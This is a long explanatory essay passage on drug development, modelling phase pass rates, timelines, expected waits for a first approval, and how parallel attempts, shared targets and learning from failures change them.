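The backward calculation gives almost the same result as the forward one, but for different reasons. Assuming 80% power, it implies that preclinical tests let through about 39% of wrong targets instead of the standard 5%. If that is right, researchers choose targets far better than chance, but their experiments are far worse at rejecting wrong ones than the 5% rate suggests.

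Both figures rest on a stronger assumption, that a wrong target is the only reason drugs fail in trials. The paper calls this a simplification and attributes about two in three late-stage failures to wrong targets. Of 100 programmes, 10 win approval. If the same share holds for all 90 failures, 60 fail because of a wrong target and 30 for other reasons. Nobody learns whether those 30 had correct targets. If all the approved drugs work, then between 10 and 40 of the 100 programmes had a correct target, compared with fewer than 7 in the backward calculation.

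That lower figure also implies, oddly, that nearly five of the ten approved drugs do not work, if 93 of 100 programmes have the wrong target and trials pass 5% of them. Hingorani and colleagues accept that many approvals may be false discoveries. A simpler explanation is that they treat all of clinical development as one trial with a 5% false-positive rate. The FDA generally expects two large trials, and a useless drug would seldom pass both.

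The share of failures caused by wrong targets may be even lower than two in three, because a drug can fail on efficacy even when its target is correct, for example if the dose is too low or treatment begins too late in the disease. Between 1996 and 2016, companies discontinued 37% of completed projects whose mechanism had produced at least one successful drug for the same disease. Toxicity and commercial decisions explain some of those discontinuations, but the mechanism clearly could work.

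The model also leaves out infections, where the target often belongs to the microbe, and cancers that depend on tumour mutations, although cancer makes up a large share of all drug programmes. For the remaining diseases, it is reasonable to conclude that wrong targets are common among drugs entering trials, and probably the majority, but the calculation cannot support a figure as exact as 92.6%.

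### Better models or more compounds

Repeating an experiment filters out many false positives, but only if the errors in the two experiments are unrelated. If researchers ran a second, independent experiment on the 1,075 positive results above, with the same power and error rate, they would keep 64 correct targets and about 50 wrong ones, and the false discovery rate would drop from 92.6% to 44%. But if a mouse version of a disease depends on a protein that the human disease does not, a second experiment in the same mice will give the same wrong answer, however carefully researchers run it.

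The important property of a laboratory model is then its *predictive validity*, or how closely its results track results in patients. It can be poor even for basic properties of a drug. Filipova and colleagues give the example of moxonidine, a blood-pressure drug whose oral bioavailability (the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream) is 88% in humans and 5% in rats. They also cite an estimate that animal tests identify only 19% of serious side effects in people. Predictive validity for efficacy is harder to measure, because drugs that fail in animals rarely go on to human trials, so nobody learns how many of them would have worked in patients.

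Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that a small gain in predictive validity can outweigh a large increase in the number of compounds screened. To see why, suppose a team scores compounds in a laboratory model and takes the one with the highest score into trials. Suppose also that the scores and the compounds' true benefits in patients both follow a bell curve. If both are measured in standard deviations above the average compound, the chosen compound's expected benefit is the expected top score multiplied by the correlation between score and benefit.

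| Compounds screened | Correlation | Expected top score | Expected benefit of the chosen compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.85 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as screening ten times as many compounds. The top score rises only slowly as the number of compounds grows, and the weaker the correlation, the less a higher score improves the expected outcome. If the correlation were zero, screening a billion compounds would work no better than picking one at random.

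A team seldom knows how well its model's results correlate with results in patients. To measure this, researchers need drugs that have been tested in both the model and patients, including some that worked in patients. For a disease with no effective treatment, they have only failures to compare.

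## What failure and restart add when attempts follow one another

We can use the pass rates to estimate how many times a team testing one candidate at a time should expect to start again. We also need the length of each phase to convert that number into years.

### How long the phases last

In their 2021 report, BIO and its partners put the average time from entering Phase I to approval at 10.5 years. Phase I took 2.3 years, Phase II 3.6, Phase III 3.3 and regulatory review 1.3. Unlike the study lengths in the FDA's guide, these figures cover whole phases. They add up to 10.5 years, so they must include the time between trials, when a sponsor analyses one set of results and prepares the next study.

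More recent totals come from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug developers and sells data about them. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, which matches the 2022 peak. IQVIA describes the 10 years as a median. The estimates change between editions. A year earlier, *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) gave 9.3 years for 2024, which is 0.4 years higher than the newer figure. The reported rise from 2024 to 2025 is 1.1 years, so a change of that size makes the rise uncertain in magnitude.

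Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, attributes the 2025 slowdown to longer gaps between trials and to trials that ran longer, partly because of enrolment. Applied Clinical Trials reports that enrolment took 16.3 months, up from 14.9 the year before, and IQVIA (2026) links the increase mainly to the volume of cancer trials. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that cancer trials enrolled faster than before but made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling. Part of the increase therefore seems to reflect which diseases companies study rather than slower recruitment for any given disease.

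The gaps between trials have changed more. They added 17 months to a typical programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, at the height of the pandemic, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*. In 2025 they grew by three months. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the causes are late decisions about which drugs to continue and teams that are not ready when the next trial could begin. Even at 17 months, the gaps take up about 15% of a 9.3-year programme.

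Individual drugs vary widely around these totals. In *Accelerating Drug Development*, Smith, Hart and colleagues timed each drug first approved between 2020 and 2024, from its first Phase I trial to its first approval anywhere in the world. They excluded COVID-19 programmes.

| Disease area | Fastest tenth took less than | Fastest quarter took less than | Median | Slowest quarter took more than |
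|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.3 years | 4.8 years | 7.6 years | 10.7 years |
| Cancer | 4.9 years | 5.7 years | 8.1 years | 11.8 years |
| Immunology | 6.2 years | 6.8 years | 9.2 years | 10.2 years |

The median across all diseases was about 8 years, lower than IQVIA's yearly totals. Smith and colleagues followed each drug individually, and they contrast this method with composite averages that pool many programmes. Counting only first approvals probably lowers the figure too, because a company has good reason to start with the disease where it expects the quickest approval.

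The fastest case they describe is Amgen's lung cancer drug Lumakras, which took about 2.8 years. Amgen extended its Phase I trial directly into a larger Phase II group. The FDA approved the drug because tumours shrank in about 36% of patients, on condition that Amgen ran further trials.

The medians in the table differ by about a fifth, while success rates in Norstella's data differ about fourfold between disease areas. If patients with one disease wait much longer for a new drug than patients with another, a higher failure rate is a more likely reason than slower trials.

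### Whether failures take as long as successes

Aryal and colleagues measured how long drugs stayed in each stage of development, from discovery to regulatory review, and found that failed stages lasted longer than successful ones. The median was 22.2 months for stages that ended in failure and 11.8 months for stages that ended in success, and the averages were 25.8 and 15.4 months. The researchers suggest that promising drugs move through development faster.

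The true difference is probably smaller. These figures pool all stages, including regulatory review. Review is short and most drugs pass it, which pulls down the figure for successes. Companies also often release trial results bit by bit before they formally end a programme, which makes failures look slower than they were.

About two-thirds of the 13,766 stage records had no outcome. Some of those drugs were still in development when the data ended in August 2019, and others had shown no activity for more than a year without any announcement that work had stopped. The records without an outcome had the longest median duration, at 34.6 months.

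The absolute lengths are also hard to reconcile with other estimates. If three phases and a review each took 15.4 months, the average for successes, they would take about five years in total, half of BIO's figure. The ratio of failure length to success length is therefore more useful than the lengths themselves. The main calculation below uses BIO's length for each phase, whether it succeeds or fails, and a later variation makes failures longer.

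### The average length of one attempt

Every attempt goes through Phase I, but only some go on to the later phases. To find the average length of an attempt, *A*, we multiply each phase's length by the chance of reaching that phase and add up the results. If d₁ to d₄ are the lengths of the three phases and the review, and p₁ to p₄ are their pass rates, then

A = d₁ + p₁d₂ + p₁p₂d₃ + p₁p₂p₃d₄.

The last pass rate, p₄, does not appear, because an application takes up the reviewers' time whether or not it succeeds. BIO's pass rates for 2011–2020 were 52.0%, 28.9%, 57.8% and 90.6%, which give these results:

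| Phase | Length | Chance of reaching it | Contribution to *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 100% | 2.30 years |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 52.0% | 1.87 years |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 15.0% | 0.50 years |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 8.7% | 0.11 years |
| Total | 10.5 years | | 4.78 years |

So an average attempt lasts about 4.8 years, less than half as long as a successful one. The likelihood of approval, *P*, is the product of all four pass rates, or 7.9%.

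Drug companies budget in much the same way. In *Project portfolio planning in the pharmaceutical industry*, Wiklund, Ytterstad and Miller (2025) multiply the cost of each phase by the chance that a project reaches it to get a new project's expected cost. They also plot the probability that a project is still in development over time. With BIO's figures, that probability is 100% for the first 2.3 years, 52% until 5.9 years, 15% until 9.2 years and 9% until 10.5 years. The area under this line is *A*.

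Phase lengths vary from drug to drug, but the formula depends only on their averages. Medians are not a substitute, because a few very slow programmes can raise the average well above the median. In the data of Aryal and colleagues, Phase I had a median length of 22.7 months and an average of 32.1 months. IQVIA's 10-year median therefore cannot simply replace BIO's 10.5-year average.

### From one attempt to the first approval

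Let *W* be the expected wait for a first approval, counted from the day the first candidate enters Phase I. The team spends *A* years on its first attempt, on average. With probability *P* the attempt succeeds and the wait is over. With probability 1 − *P* it fails, and the team is back where it started, with an expected wait of *W* still ahead. So

W = A + (1 − P)W,

which rearranges to

W = A / P.

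For the imaginary two-phase process, the formula gives 1.5 / 0.25 = 6 years, as before.

With BIO's figures, the wait is

W = 4.78 / 0.0787 ≈ 61 years.

The time multiplier is 61 / 10.5, or about 5.8.

The same formula appears in the mathematics of restart, which also covers searches and chemical reactions. Belan (2017), in *Restart could optimize the probability of success in a Bernoulli trial*, expresses the average time to completion as the average length of one run divided by the chance that the run finishes before a restart. The arithmetic is the same even though a restart there can interrupt a run in progress, whereas a drug team usually restarts because the candidate has failed. The formula requires each new run to be an independent copy of the first, with the same odds, which is a strong assumption for drugs.

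On average, the team enters Phase I 12.7 times, Phase II 6.6 times and Phase III 1.9 times, and submits 1.1 applications. It spends 29.2 years in Phase I, 23.8 in Phase II, 6.3 in Phase III and 1.4 waiting for regulators. Phase III trials are the largest, but they account for only about a tenth of the total time because so few candidates reach them.

### Why the wait is not 12.7 times as long

With *P* at 7.9%, the team needs 1/*P*, or about 12.7, attempts on average. It is tempting to multiply 12.7 by 10.5 years, which gives 133 years. That would be right only if every failure came at the very end, after the regulator had finished its review. Most failures come much earlier:

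| How the attempt ends | Share of attempts | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in Phase I | 48.0% | 2.3 years |
| Fails in Phase II | 37.0% | 5.9 years |
| Fails in Phase III | 6.3% | 9.2 years |
| Fails at regulatory review | 0.8% | 10.5 years |
| Wins approval | 7.9% | 10.5 years |

The average failure takes 4.3 years, or 41% of a successful run. An average of 11.7 failures come before the first success, so they take about 50 years, and the success takes another 10.5. Measured in successful runs, that is

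1 + 11.7 × 0.41 ≈ 5.8.

The delay depends on when candidates fail as well as how often. If failed candidates all failed on the day they entered Phase I, the multiplier would be 1 regardless of the failure rate. Two diseases with the same likelihood of approval can have very different waits if candidates usually fail in Phase I for one and in Phase III for the other.

### Half of such efforts would finish sooner

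The average of 12.7 attempts is not the most typical outcome, because a few very long runs of failures raise it. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. It passes one-half at the ninth attempt:

1 − 0.921⁹ ≈ 52%.

The median number of attempts is therefore 9. A team that needed nine might lose four candidates in Phase I, three in Phase II and one in Phase III before it succeeded. Its wait would be

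4 × 2.3 + 3 × 5.9 + 9.2 + 10.5 = 46.6 years.

The median wait across all possible histories is slightly shorter, at roughly 45 years, compared with the average of 61.

The waiting time would vary widely between teams. About 8% would succeed on the first attempt, after 10.5 years, and about a third would succeed within five attempts. But one team in ten would still have no approval after 28 attempts, or about 120 years of work. The median may be more useful for estimating the likely wait for a treatment for a particular disease. The average is better for adding up the delay across many diseases, because that total includes the very long waits.

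### Time lost between attempts

So far, the next candidate has entered Phase I on the day the last one failed. If each failure instead costs a gap of *g* years before the next candidate is ready, the team pays that gap once for every failure. It can expect (1 − *P*)/*P* failures before its first success, so

W = A/P + g(1 − P)/P.

By BIO's figures, an average of 11.7 attempts fail before one succeeds, so a one-year gap after each failure adds 11.7 years. This raises the expected wait from 61 to 72 years and the multiplier from 5.8 to 6.9.

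The gap can be much longer if nobody has prepared another candidate. The table uses The Scientist's estimates for discovery and preclinical work, with the midpoint of the range for preclinical work. It assumes that the work always produces a candidate fit for trials.

| What happens after each failure | Gap | Expected wait | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another candidate is ready for Phase I | None | 61 years | 5.8 |
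| The next trial needs some preparation | 1 year | 72 years | 6.9 |
| The team returns to preclinical work | 2.5 years | 90 years | 8.6 |
| The team returns to discovery | 8.5 years | 160 years | 15.3 |

In the last row, the team spends more time looking for candidates than testing them in people. The multiplier also exceeds 12.7, because the time for a successful run starts at Phase I and excludes this earlier work.

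Adding a year between attempts would lengthen the expected wait far more than adding a year to a late phase. An extra year in Phase III would add only 1.9 years, because the team enters Phase III 1.9 times on average. An extra year in Phase I would add 12.7 years.

The gaps between attempts could grow even longer if a company stops work on a drug without announcing it. Other researchers may then wait for results that never come, or spend years on a similar compound without knowing that the idea has already failed.

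### How much the inputs matter

The 61 years depends on which pass rates we use. Keeping BIO's phase lengths and changing only the rates gives the following waits:

| Source of pass rates | Likelihood of approval | Average attempt | Expected wait | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aryal and colleagues, unadjusted rates | 12.1% | 5.5 years | 45 years | 4.3 |
| Hay and colleagues | 10.4% | 5.5 years | 52 years | 5.0 |
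| BIO and partners, 2021 report | 7.9% | 4.8 years | 61 years | 5.8 |
| Norstella | 6.7% | 4.5 years | 68 years | 6.5 |

The 12.1% is probably too high, because it leaves out programmes with no recorded outcome, many of which companies may have dropped.

The other three rows, which come from the same database, show that the expected wait does not grow in proportion to the number of attempts. Between the periods that Hay and colleagues and Norstella covered, the average number of attempts per approval rose by 56%, from 9.6 to 15.0, but the expected wait rose by only 29%. Most of the extra failures came in Phase I, which shortened the average attempt and partly offset the lower success rate.

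Using phase lengths from a different dataset changes the estimated wait little. Aryal and colleagues found that drugs spent an average of 2.7 years in Phase I, 3.0 in Phase II, 2.6 in Phase III and 1.1 in review, counting drugs that advanced, failed or had no recorded outcome. Combined with BIO's pass rates, these lengths give a wait of 60 years. The close match is partly luck, since their longer Phase I offsets their shorter later phases, and the times for drugs still in development were incomplete.

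The length of failed phases matters more. In the data of Aryal and colleagues, failures lasted about two-thirds longer than successes on average. If failed phases are longer by that much, and BIO's lengths describe phases that drugs passed, an average attempt would last 6.6 years and the expected wait would be 83 years.

BIO's lengths include the gaps between trials, but a sponsor that drops a drug after Phase II does not need to prepare for Phase III. If the 17 months of gaps are split equally between the periods after Phase I and Phase II, and failed programmes skip the gap that would have come next, an average attempt lasts 4.2 years and the wait falls to 53 years. The saving is probably smaller, because a sponsor may spend part of that gap deciding whether to stop.

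The total wait also depends on how long successful development takes. If every phase lengthened by the same proportion, the multiplier would stay at 5.8. The rise from 8.9 to 10 years that IQVIA reports for 2025 would then add about six years to the wait for a team testing one candidate at a time.

### What would have to be true

The 61-year figure is the average wait in a limiting case, in which a single team tests one candidate at a time, never gives up, and has the same chance of success at every attempt. It is not a forecast for any disease.

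If the odds of success stayed constant, a team that had failed ten times, which would take about 43 years, would still have an expected wait of 61 more years, the same as at the start. Real researchers would change their expectations. They might have learned enough to choose a better candidate, or they might suspect that all ten drugs failed for the same reason and that the eleventh will too.

Learning even a little from each failure can shorten the wait considerably. If the chance of success started at 7.9% and rose by one percentage point after every failure, a team would need 7.7 attempts on average instead of 12.7. The expected wait would fall from 61 years to about 39, assuming the average failure still took 4.3 years. But the team may learn almost nothing about which drug to try next from a trial that stops because too few patients enrol or because the sponsor merges with another company.

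The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, so one candidate's failure does not change the odds for the next. If candidates share a cause of failure, such as a wrong target, they are not independent, and the wait can be much longer.

Teams also do not persist indefinitely. A team that gave up after nine failures would have a 48% chance of never producing a drug, and its patients would have to wait for someone else to begin. The formula leaves out that outcome because it assumes that approval always comes eventually.

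For most common diseases, the least realistic condition is that a new attempt starts only after the last one has failed. Several companies often test drugs for the same disease at once. If one candidate fails while another is already in Phase II, patients wait only for the second candidate's remaining trials.

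## How parallel attempts shorten the wait and shared causes lengthen it

The 61-year wait comes from testing one candidate at a time. If several companies each test their own drug for the disease, the wait can fall to about a quarter of that, as long as the drugs do not all fail for the same reason.

### How many attempts make one success likely

Suppose that *N* attempts enter Phase I on the same day, each with the same independent chance of approval, *P*. The chance of at least one approval is the same as if one team tested them in turn:

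1 − (1 − P)ᴺ.

But parallel attempts of average length all finish within 10.5 years. With *P* at 7.9%, 29 attempts give a 91% chance of at least one success. A 99% chance requires about twice as many attempts as a 90% chance.

Hingorani and colleagues make the same calculation starting earlier, at preclinical work, and find that it takes 114 programmes for a 90% chance and 34 for a 50% chance. About 4% of preclinical programmes lead to a licensed drug. They halve this to about 2% to get the success rate for targets rather than compounds, because a successful target has a median of two licensed drugs.

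The resulting 2% is probably too low, because halving corrects for successful programmes that share a target but not for failed ones that do. Suppose 100 programmes cover only 50 targets and produce four drugs on two of them. Then 4% of the targets have succeeded, and a 90% chance of at least one success takes 57 targets instead of 114.

### The wait when new attempts start every year

Companies do not all start on the same day, so a more realistic model has new attempts entering Phase I all the time. Let the *start rate*, λ, be the number of new attempts at the same medical problem each year. Since a share *P* of them will succeed, a future success enters Phase I on average λ*P* times a year, and the first one enters after about 1/(λ*P*) years. It then needs its own run time, *D*, to reach approval:

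W ≈ 1/(λP) + D.

If one attempt starts each year, with *P* at 7.9% and *D* at 10.5 years, the wait is 12.7 + 10.5 = 23.2 years. The table compares this with faster start rates and with the single team from the sequential calculation. The number of attempts under way at once is the start rate multiplied by the average length of an attempt, 4.8 years.

| New attempts a year | Expected wait | Time multiplier | Attempts under way at once | Attempts begun before the first approval |
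|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 61 years | 5.8 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 | 23.2 years | 2.2 | 5 | 23 |
| 3 | 14.7 years | 1.4 | 14 | 44 |
| 10 | 11.8 years | 1.1 | 48 | 118 |

When attempts run in parallel, a failure doesn't hold up the next attempt, so the failure rate affects only the first term of the formula. Halving the success rate would add 1.3 years to the wait at ten starts a year, compared with 12.7 years at one start a year.

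The formula uses the same run time for every successful drug, which makes the wait slightly too long when many attempts are under way, because a fast drug can finish before a slower one that started earlier. If successful run times were spread evenly between 5 and 16 years, with the same average of 10.5, the wait at ten starts a year would be 9.7 years instead of 11.8. At one start a year the wait would barely change, because a second successful drug would seldom start soon enough after the first to finish before it.

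### What the extra speed costs

Running more attempts in parallel brings the first approval sooner, but each further year saved takes more extra attempts than the last. If companies start three attempts a year instead of one, the first approval comes 8.5 years earlier, but they begin 21 more attempts before it. Starting ten a year instead of three saves another three years but takes another 74 attempts.

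Much of that money is still useful, because the attempts under way when the first drug wins approval can still succeed, and a second or third drug may help patients who do badly on the first. In the long run, BIO's pass rates imply about 12.7 entries into Phase I per approval, however quickly companies start new attempts. Running attempts in parallel therefore doesn't change the total cost of a given number of drugs, but companies have to pay it sooner and before they know which attempts will work.

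*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and Dunwiddie, 2010) calls productivity the pharmaceutical industry's grand challenge, and the number of candidates behind each approval is a large part of the problem. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, which covers 2010–2019, reports 8.5 Phase I trials, 5.1 Phase II trials and 1.8 Phase III trials per approved product. BIO's rates imply 12.7, 6.6 and 1.9. In relative terms, the pass rates differ most in Phase II, where BIO's is 29% and the 2010–2019 study's numbers imply about 35%. That study also estimates that the National Institutes of Health, the main American public funder of medical research, spent $75.4 million per approval on trials of candidates that failed, in addition to what companies spent.

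Sponsors can hold costs down by starting many candidates and paying for large trials only for those that do well in small ones. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*, which models the cost of new products for diseases with little commercial appeal, puts Phase I for a complex vaccine at $2.5 million and Phase III at $223 million. The totals are still large for a funder that cannot expect much revenue. *Analysis of the health product pipeline for poverty-related and neglected diseases* lists 16 needed products that are unlikely to launch from the current pipeline. Developing one of each, starting from preclinical work, would cost between $5.5 billion and $14.2 billion in total.

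### Patients and ideas run short

Companies that can pay for more trials may still not find enough patients for them. With ten attempts starting each year, BIO's figures imply about 19 programmes in Phase II and five in Phase III at any one time, all recruiting people with the same disease. Too few participants is already the most common reason recorded in public registries for stopping a trial. If competition for patients lengthened a successful attempt from 10.5 years to 13.5, companies starting ten attempts a year would be no faster than companies starting three.

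A shortage of good ideas may limit drug development more than a shortage of patients. Hingorani and colleagues assume in their model that drugs can act on 4,000 human proteins, 20 of which play a causal role in any given disease. If 50 programmes each picked a different protein at random, there would be a 22% chance that at least one picked a causal protein. With 200 programmes, the chance would be 64%. Researchers choose much better than that, but the example shows why adding programmes without more evidence about which proteins to target is expensive.

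Fewer new targets are also entering development. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* counts about 100 in 2015 and about 30 in 2024, although the number of drugs in development nearly doubled in that time, to about 21,000. About a quarter of the 13,600 drug–target pairs in its analysis involve 37 targets. Two of these, EGFR in cancer and the GLP-1 receptor in diabetes and obesity, have 208 drugs each. L.E.K. sells strategy advice to drug companies. It had to leave out about 11,000 drugs with no specified target, so if companies have become slower to disclose new targets, the true decline is smaller.

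### Why an 8% average can mean 53 attempts

So far, every attempt has had the same odds. Now suppose that half of all targets give each drug a 15% chance of approval and the other half give it 1%. The average is 8%, which suggests 12.5 attempts per success. But a team that picks one target at random and stays with it needs far more on average:

½ × 1/0.15 + ½ × 1/0.01 = 3.3 + 50 = 53.3 attempts.

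This is because a poor target adds much more to the wait than a good target takes away. A team on a good target needs about seven attempts to succeed, six fewer than the 12.5 expected from the average success rate. A team on a poor target needs 100, almost 90 more. The median rises much less, from 9 attempts to 13, because most of the added wait falls on teams with poor targets.

Parallel attempts shorten the wait less if they all use the same target. At three starts a year, the expected wait is 28 years when every attempt shares one randomly chosen target, and just under 15 years when each attempt has a new one. Failures on a shared target are correlated because a poor target lowers every attempt's chance of success.

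The team can work out which kind of target it probably has from its own failures:

| Failures so far on one target | Chance that it is a good target | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 46% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 32% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.6% |

The team learns little about a target from one failure, but after ten it has good reason to move on. If it switched to a new random target after every ten failures, it would need about 17 attempts on average instead of 53. Switching after every failure would reduce the average to 12.5, but might not take the fewest years, because a new target may require years of discovery work, while a second compound for the old target may be ready.

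Some targets can never work, however many drugs are tried. Suppose that half of all targets give each drug a 16% chance and the other half give it none, so that the average is again 8%. Half of the teams that never switch targets will then never succeed, which makes the expected wait infinite. Running 29 attempts in parallel on one target gives a 50% chance of success, and more attempts on that target cannot raise it. Running them on 29 separate targets would give a 91% chance. Switching targets after every ten failures again helps, bringing the average wait to about 18 attempts.

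### Evidence that real odds are unequal

People who plan drug development already assume that some candidates are much more likely to succeed than others. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* assumes the same cost and length for each phase for "complex" and "unprecedented" vaccines, but a Phase II success rate of 22% for complex vaccines and 5% for unprecedented ones. Its assumptions imply that a complex vaccine has a 7% chance of passing all three phases, and an unprecedented one has a 1% chance. The average attempt at an unprecedented vaccine is cheaper, at about $15 million in trial costs compared with $34 million, because fewer candidates reach Phase III, but each success costs about three times as much. The success rates are model inputs rather than measurements, but they differ by about as much as one would expect if some vaccines rest on proven biology and others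 do not.

Independent odds cannot explain the record of Alzheimer's drug development. Companies began 1,120 Alzheimer's programmes between 1995 and 2014, according to Hingorani and colleagues. With an independent 4% chance of success each, those programmes would have produced about 45 drugs. Yet the FDA approved no new active ingredient for the disease between 2003 and 2021.

Many of the programmes relied on the same idea, that a protein fragment called amyloid-β drives the disease. By April 2016, companies had discontinued up to 93 projects that targeted it, though some drugs may have been counted twice. If each project had an independent 4% chance of success, all 93 would fail about 2% of the time. The odds were evidently far worse than average for a long time, although regulators have since approved drugs that clear amyloid.

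This clustering is common. In *The clinical trials puzzle*, Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási (2023) examined records of 356,403 trials and found that over 96% of drug trials involved targets that earlier trials had tested. That figure overstates the crowding among new drugs, because half of the trials tested only drugs that were already approved. Of the 339 new drugs that entered trials between 2011 and 2020, only 88 had a novel target. The researchers also found that the odds of a protein becoming the target of a new drug are eight times as high when ten drugs already target it as when none do.

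A company that follows others to a proven target takes less scientific risk, because it knows that the target matters in the disease. Companies that follow others to an unproven target lack that knowledge and may all be drawing the same wrong conclusion from the same papers, so twenty programmes can amount to little more than one test of the idea.

### What happened to 15,101 ideas

A *mechanism–indication pair* is one way of acting on the body, tried against one disease, such as blocking the stomach's acid pump to treat a duodenal ulcer. With these pairs, we can see how often companies returned to an idea after it failed. In April 2016, the commercial database Cortellis held 15,101 pairs, drawn from 22,587 projects over about 20 years. Hingorani and colleagues calculate that this is only 0.04% of the possible pairings of druggable proteins with diseases.

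| Status of the pair | Number | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 2,414 | 16% | At least one drug got as far as an application for approval |
| Unvalidated | 8,066 | 53% | Companies discontinued at least one project, and no drug got that far |
| Emerging | 4,621 | 31% | Every project was still running, and none had got that far |

Of the pairs with a known result, 23% were validated. This differs from the likelihood of approval because it counts pairs rather than programmes, a single application validates a pair however many other drugs failed, and some applications do not succeed.

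Companies gave up on most of the unvalidated pairs after one project. Of the 8,066 pairs, 6,671 (83%) had just one discontinued project, and 93% of those had no other project running.

One reading is that companies avoided dead ends. Some of the ideas may have had so little scientific support that a single failure was enough to expose them. The money could then go to something new, and much of it apparently did, since about 75% of the projects still running in 2016 pursued emerging pairs. Vasan and colleagues found that few new drugs have novel targets, which is compatible with this because a company can try an old target against a new disease.

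The other reading is that companies dropped good ideas early. Some mechanisms that eventually produced important drugs have very poor records:

| Mechanism and disease | Successful projects | Completed projects | Example of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the NS5B enzyme in hepatitis C | 2 | 49 | Sofosbuvir |
| Blocking 5-lipoxygenase in asthma | 1 | 30 | Zileuton |
| Blocking renin in high blood pressure | 1 | 24 | Aliskiren |

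Anyone who judged these mechanisms by one randomly chosen project would almost certainly have rejected them. Renin inhibitors failed mainly because the body handled the candidate drugs badly, not because renin was the wrong target. Sofosbuvir belongs to a class that greatly improved hepatitis C treatment, although toxicity and viral resistance had made its target very difficult. The counts do not show how many failures came before the first success, so they cannot show how long researchers had to persist.

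What we can learn from a single failure depends on its cause. Suppose a mechanism has a 30% chance of being sound, and a company runs an efficacy trial that would detect a sound mechanism 80% of the time and wrongly support an unsound one 5% of the time. If the trial finds no benefit, the chance that the mechanism is sound drops to 8%. If the company instead stops the project after a merger, the chance is still 30%, but the database records a discontinued project in both cases.

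It is unclear from the 83% which reading is right, because the database does not show how many of the single projects ended before any human took the drug. It also tends to label early projects with a broad disease category and later ones with a specific category, so an idea that seems abandoned under one name may have continued under another. Still, companies stop so many trials for business reasons or lack of patients that some of the 6,671 pairs are probably sound. If one in twenty were, that would be more than 300 missed treatments, compared with 2,414 validated pairs.

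Companies also made the opposite mistake. They discontinued at least five projects on each of 193 unvalidated pairs, with an average of eight per pair, and these few pairs account for 14% of all discontinued projects on unvalidated pairs. The longest run was 28 failures, for drugs that block the enzyme ACAT to treat atherosclerosis (the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries). In some of these cases, several companies probably started at about the same time from the same evidence, before any could learn from another's failure.

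### Learning works against the delay, but takes time

Failures can improve later attempts as well as warn people away from them. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drug candidates to later drugs with similar molecules and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs. If so, the success rate understates the value of novel attempts, since it counts a drug as a failure even if it led to a successful one. But companies find incremental candidates easier to evaluate, and a company has little reason to pay for lessons that mostly benefit its rivals. Both factors may push companies towards crowded targets.

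Lessons from a failed candidate also help less when they come late. At three starts a year, companies have begun about 18 attempts by the time the first candidate finishes Phase II, after 5.9 years. If that candidate's target is wrong, the others may already be far along in testing the same target. Testing in parallel saves years compared with testing one candidate at a time, but companies give up much of what they could have learned from each attempt before starting the next.

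A funder can compromise by working in batches. Suppose it can afford 20 attempts, each with an independent 8% chance of success. Starting all of them at once gives an 81% chance of at least one success. If it starts ten, waits about six years for the Phase II results, and learns enough to raise the odds to 12% for the other ten, the overall chance rises to 88%, but any success from the second batch arrives about six years later. For a disease that kills many people every year, starting all 20 at once may still be the better choice.

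### COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccine development combined parallel candidates with overlapping trial phases. In 2020, the American government's Operation Warp Speed backed six candidates that used three technologies, and manufacturers began making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer and BioNTech put all three phases into one continuous trial. Volunteers first received their vaccine in April 2020, and it got its first emergency authorisation less than eight months later, in December. Full approval in the United States followed in August 2021. Merck abandoned its two candidates in January 2021 after they produced weak immune responses, but other vaccines were already in use by then, so the public lost little time.

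Overlapping the phases would not be worthwhile for most drugs. By BIO's figures, 71% of drugs that enter Phase II fail there, so a sponsor that started Phase III without waiting for the results would usually pay for a large trial of a drug it was about to drop. In the pandemic, the harm from delay was great enough to justify that risk, and infection was so widespread that trials could show a difference between vaccine and placebo within months.

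Earlier failures helped too. In 2013, researchers halted an HIV vaccine trial for lack of efficacy. The vaccine relied on DNA that had to reach the cell nucleus, and later analysis found that the DNA often broke down on the way. Messenger RNA, which Pfizer and Moderna used, does not need to enter the nucleus, and the HIV result was one of the reasons researchers turned to it.

However, the six candidates were not fully independent, because all of them trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. Using three technologies protected the effort against a weak formulation or a manufacturing problem, but all six would have failed if immunity to the spike had not prevented disease.

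## How long new drug targets have taken in practice

The 61-year wait for a team that tests one candidate at a time and the shorter waits for companies working in parallel are calculated figures. Researchers have also measured how long real targets took to yield a drug. Their results range from under ten years to more than forty, mostly because they start counting at different events.

### From the first papers to an approved drug

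In *Timelines of translational science*, McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017) measure a drug's timeline from when research on its target starts to grow quickly. They studied the 138 new drugs the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014, excluding diagnostics and new versions of old drugs. They counted the papers on each drug's target in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

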